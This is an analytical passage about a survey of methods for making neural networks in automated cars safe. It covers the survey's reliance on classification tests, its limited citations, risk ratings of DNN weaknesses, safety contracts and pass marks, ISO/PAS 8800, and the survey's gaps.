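Much of the work in the survey relied on classification tests. Researchers had mostly tested changes to the loss and methods for making compressed networks robust on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Most attacks and attribution methods were also designed for or demonstrated on classification. Exceptions included the work on video and on the shapes of predicted objects, which dealt with segmentation from the start.

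Results on classification may not carry over to detection, because a detector can fail in more ways. It can put a box in the wrong place, report one person twice or find only two people in a group of three. The amount of computation a method needs also changes with the task. One uncertainty method calculates how much a network would have to relearn if its prediction were true. Houben and colleagues think this might be feasible for detection but too computationally demanding for segmentation, where every pixel is a prediction. Classification tests can also exaggerate the danger of printed patterns, which fool a classifier more easily than a detector.

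The gap persists in at least one newer field. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews work on how likely a random disturbance is to change a network's output. Such disturbances are closer to everyday driving than worst-case attacks are. Of the 15 methods in the overview, 12 were for image classification alone, and none was for object detection or segmentation.

A few sections of the survey barely connect their method to safety. The section on hyperparameter optimization, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate, compares search algorithms and recommends closer integration with architecture search. It does not mention that developers can search for the most robust network instead of the most accurate one. The section on quantization explains in detail how to limit rounding errors, but does not discuss whether those errors could make a detector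 miss a pedestrian.

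## How later work on automotive safety has used the survey

By September 2024, the Dimensions database had recorded 25 citations of the version in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues. That figure may leave out papers that cite only the 2021 preprint. Fifty-five users of Mendeley, a program for organising research papers, had saved the chapter. Of these, 21 gave computer science as their field, three gave engineering, and the fields of 20 were unknown. The numbers are small, but they are not evidence that the survey reached many safety engineers, one of its two intended audiences.

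Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, cite the survey as a general reference for the weaknesses of DNNs. Abrecht and colleagues mention it as a work about mitigations. *SURE-Val* (2023), a paper on which road users matter when testing a car's perception in cities, also lists the survey in its references. None of these papers appears to base a safety argumentation on it, though three papers are too few to rule out that others do.

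Two of the three also share authors with the survey. Abrecht and Woehrle co-wrote both works, and Svetlana Pavlitska is apparently the Svetlana Pavlitskaya from the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe who co-wrote the survey. Their citations are therefore weak evidence that the survey has reached researchers outside the group that produced it.

### Rating the five weaknesses

Pavlitska and colleagues try to work out which weaknesses of DNNs pose the greatest risks in an automated car. They cite the survey in their opening sentence, but take their five categories of weakness directly from Sämann and colleagues. They considered lists from two standards documents and found one too broad and the other too loosely connected to how a network behaves.

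They assess each weakness with two procedures from existing automotive standards. Hazard analysis and risk assessment, from ISO 26262, covers accidental harm. Engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. Threat analysis and risk assessment, from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. Engineers rate the impact of an attack and how feasible it is.

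Pavlitska and colleagues analyse a camera-based perception module that passes its results to a separate planning module. It is part of a car of at least SAE level 3, the level at which a car drives itself under certain conditions but the driver must take over when asked. In one scenario, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle and the network detects an empty road. They rate the impact as high, because the car could crash, and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rate the overall risk as high and suggest adversarial training as one remedy.

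| Weakness | Hazard in the safety analysis | Risk in the security analysis | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The car hits an object that the network missed in unfamiliar conditions | High in both scenarios | Augmentation, out-of-distribution detection, uncertainty estimates, retraining |
| Efficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Medium if scenes change fast, low if output is slow | Faster models, scheduling, monitoring |
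| Explainability | Engineers overlook a failure because they cannot debug the model | Medium | Explanation methods, logging |
| Plausibility | The car reacts to an obstacle that does not exist | Medium | Plausibility constraints |
| Robustness | A manipulated input leads to a crash or a missed object | High in all three scenarios | Robust and adversarial training, attack detection, checks on training data |

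Pavlitska and colleagues identify poor generalisation and poor robustness as the most critical weaknesses. They do not consider a lack of explainability directly hazardous, but say it makes safety harder to check and attacks harder to notice. They see a lack of plausibility as a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, since an attacker could insert objects that make no sense in the scene.

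Some of the safety ratings depend on assumptions about the driver. Implausible outputs, such as a phantom obstacle, are rated for a car whose driver may be able to regain control, while manipulated inputs are rated for a car of level 4 or above, which does not rely on a driver as a fallback. But nobody in such a car could be counted on to deal with a phantom obstacle either, so part of the difference between the ratings for plausibility and robustness comes from the choice of car.

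Pavlitska and colleagues admit that their risk levels are inherently subjective. They relied on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts, and say that future work could add both. Their table is therefore more useful as a template than as a ranking. A manufacturer could follow the same steps with its own car and data, and might reach different ratings.

Most of the remedies in the table have a section in the survey, but Pavlitska and colleagues do not refer to the survey for these remedies. A team that had rated generalisation as a high risk, for example, could use the survey to look up options for out-of-distribution detection and compare their drawbacks, though it would still have to show that the chosen method made its car safer.

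### From a test result to evidence

Suppose a team installs an out-of-distribution detector that flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects in a test. Before the team can use that result to support a claim about the car, it has to explain why 95 per cent is enough and why the test objects are a fair sample of what the car will meet. It also has to decide what the car should do when the detector raises an alarm. Houben and colleagues say that engineers need to connect test results to claims about the car, but do not show how.

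A chapter on safety assurance in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, another product of KI Absicherung, is about this step. It does not cite the survey, although both appear in the same volume. For the weaknesses of DNNs, it cites the papers by Sämann and colleagues and by Willers and colleagues, among others.

They recommend starting with a safety contract, which sets out what the network must guarantee and what it may assume about the rest of the system. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague, so the contract has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance at which the network must detect one and how much of the person may be hidden. The assumptions may include a camera image of known quality and a separate component that compares the network's output with radar and laser data.

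The contract also needs a pass mark, and the chapter's example is a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95 per cent, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. This rate is the share of inputs for which the network detects correctly with confidence above a threshold, such as 70 per cent. Because the errors must be spread equally, a network that makes most of its errors at night, for example, would fail.

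A pass mark of 95 per cent makes sense for a machine that can kill people only if other parts of the car catch most of the remaining errors. Suppose the network misses 5 of every 100 pedestrians and the other sensors miss 2 of every 100. If these misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000, cases. But heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so the true figure could be much higher. An engineer therefore needs to know how well the rest of the car catches the network's errors to set a sensible pass mark.

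The chapter describes four kinds of evidence:

- Measured failure rates show how often the network is wrong in tests.
- Tests for particular insufficiencies show, for instance, whether it still works when the image is blurred.
- Evidence about development shows whether measures such as better training data had the intended effect.
- Evidence about operation shows whether safeguards in the moving car work, such as a monitor that recognises unfamiliar scenes.

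Measured failure rates are the most direct evidence, but no test can cover every street scene. The other kinds of evidence must give engineers reason to believe that the measured rate also holds in untested situations. The survey includes methods for all of this. Calibration measures and adversarial attacks can reveal insufficiencies, data augmentation is used during development, and uncertainty estimates can help while the car is driving.

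One example in the chapter shows how engineers can find a weakness that an average score does not show. They plotted the size of each pedestrian in the image against how well the network had detected that person. Larger figures were generally easier to detect, but the network detected some of them poorly. The engineers looked at those images and found that some showed people on bicycles. They could then test the hypothesis that the network does not detect cyclists well enough.

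The chapter divides such work among four roles. A method developer implements a mitigation, and a test engineer designs a test of its effectiveness. A data engineer checks whether there are enough data for a statistically meaningful result, and a safety engineer decides whether that result is valid evidence. If the mitigation does not work well enough, the team combines it with others or picks a new one from a catalogue. The survey would be an obvious source for that catalogue.

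They conclude that a convincing safety case is possible, but only if engineers design the system around the network's known weaknesses and can estimate the remaining failures with enough confidence. They leave open how much remaining risk society should accept and how to weigh different pieces of evidence. These are large gaps, because an argument can include dozens of good test results and still not establish that the car is safe enough.

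The industry consensus that Fraunhofer IAIS announced at the end of the project was likewise about methods, including those for validation and testing. Fraunhofer IAIS did not report that the partners had shown any particular pedestrian detector to be safe enough for the road.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, offer a more detailed procedure for setting pass marks. A team breaks each safety concern down until it can write requirements that a system either meets or fails. For a driverless regional train, the team breaks "lack of robustness" down into specific conditions it can test, such as fog or heavy rain. Some requirements involve no measurement; a certain number of independent experts may have to approve the reasons for the network's design, with more experts for more critical applications.

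Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can give false confidence in the whole system. They want safety engineers, AI specialists and application experts to discuss whether the evidence is adequate and record their reasons. The final decision still rests on expert judgement, but this makes it easier to audit.

### Standards and a successor project

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full international standard. Pavlitska and colleagues say that it gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks of the standards they compare, and note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions DNNs. They say ISO/PAS 8800 addresses shortcomings in robustness, generalisation and explainability,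 and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation.

The survey also covers all of these topics, but they were common in the research literature, so the overlap does not show influence. Before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, Abrecht and colleagues wrote that the concept of safety concerns had inspired it. But that concept comes from the paper by Willers and colleagues, which Abrecht co-wrote, not from the survey. Fraunhofer IAIS planned to take results into standards work on ISO/PAS 8800 and at ASAM, an association that develops technical standards for the car industry, but these were the results of the whole project. There is no good evidence that the survey itself shaped the standard.

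KI Absicherung's influence on later German research is easier to establish. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a successor project that builds on its results. The successor has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million, and runs from March 2025 to February 2028. Its test case is again pedestrian detection, which the partners will study in three use cases of increasing complexity, using both real and synthetic data.

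Safe AI Engineering covers the whole life of an AI function, from planning to monitoring on the road. The partners want to connect their tests to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and to prepare the way for official approval. The partners include TÜV AI.Lab, which works on testing and certifying AI, and the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. Fraunhofer IKS helps lead the work on the safety argument. It plans to write safety requirements as contracts, much like those in the book's assurance chapter, and to calculate how far a system fulfils them.

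Nearly three years after KI Absicherung ended, many of the same companies and institutes began another large project on how to argue that a pedestrian detector is safe. The new project is a direct attempt to supply what the survey left out, and it shows how much work remained.

### Where the survey falls short

Nobody appears to have published a critique devoted to the survey, but it can be compared with other reviews. Houben and colleagues do not explain in their introduction or discussion how they searched for papers or decided which to include. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) list their search terms and the seven databases they used. They searched for papers from January 2015 to September 2020 and ended up with 217.

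Another team could repeat that search and check what it missed. A reader of the survey cannot tell whether a method is absent because nobody had published it or because the section's author did not know of it or did not think it important. This is a particular drawback in a safety argument, where engineers may have to explain why they chose one method over the alternatives.

Systematic searches have gaps as well. Tambon and colleagues searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, and narrowed the results with words such as "automotive" and "avionic". They also excluded work on security and any work that improved performance without offering a safety guarantee. Such a search could easily miss a general paper on compression that a specialist would know to include. However, Tambon and colleagues also found too little variety in datasets and types of model, which fits the survey's criticism of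 methods that researchers had tried only on image classification.

Houben and colleagues ran no experiments for the survey. They report results from papers that used different networks, datasets and measures, so an engineer cannot learn from these results whether an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout would reveal more errors in the same pedestrian detector on the same computer. Houben and colleagues also do not rank the methods by maturity. Many sections include comments on what is still missing, but without a common scale it is hard to tell whether a calibration method or a pruning method is closer to use in a car.

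The lack of pass/fail thresholds is easier to defend, because an acceptable error rate depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and the streets where it drives, so no general survey could give a single figure. Houben and colleagues also say that the methods alone will not make a system safe. But they could have followed one method from a test result to a claim in a safety argument, as the assurance chapter does in outline. That example would have helped safety engineers more than more references would.

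Another limit is the focus on single networks that process camera images. A car also has to combine data from its sensors, predict where people will go and plan its own path. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise restrict their analysis to cameras, on the grounds that many driving systems depend heavily on them.

The survey also predates the spread of transformers and end-to-end models in driving research. Transformers are networks that learn which parts of their input to relate to each other, and large language models are built on them. An end-to-end model replaces the separate steps of perception, prediction and planning with one network. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe research on predicting other road users' movements with transformers and language models, and on end-to-end designs for the entire driving task.

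An end-to-end model does not have to produce a list of pedestrians. Testers may then have no boxes to count or confidence scores to calibrate, so they would have to judge the car's driving instead. Many of the survey's detection and segmentation methods would be of little direct use. They remain relevant to cars with a separate perception module, a design that Pavlitska and colleagues still treated as standard in 2026.

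Ullrich and colleagues raise another problem with newer systems. Developers often fine-tune a large network that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so proofs or tests of the original network no longer count as evidence. The developers have to test the fine-tuned network with data from the task it will perform.

Ullrich and colleagues also cover two subjects that Houben and colleagues largely leave out, technical standards and regulation (including the rules in the EU, the United States and China). They find that AI safety standards for cars lag behind general AI standards in how they cover data and the whole life of a system. Differences between national rules make it even harder to sell the same car in several markets.

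Ullrich and colleagues propose treating the training data as a set of hidden assumptions about the world and continually checking them. If a car's out-of-distribution detector shows that the streets no longer resemble the training data, the manufacturer can restrict where the car drives or change the system. Houben and colleagues discuss such detectors mainly as a research topic and say little about what a manufacturer should do after an alarm. Ullrich and colleagues make the detectors part of a continuing process, but concede that their definition of this approach is broad and that future research will have to refine it.
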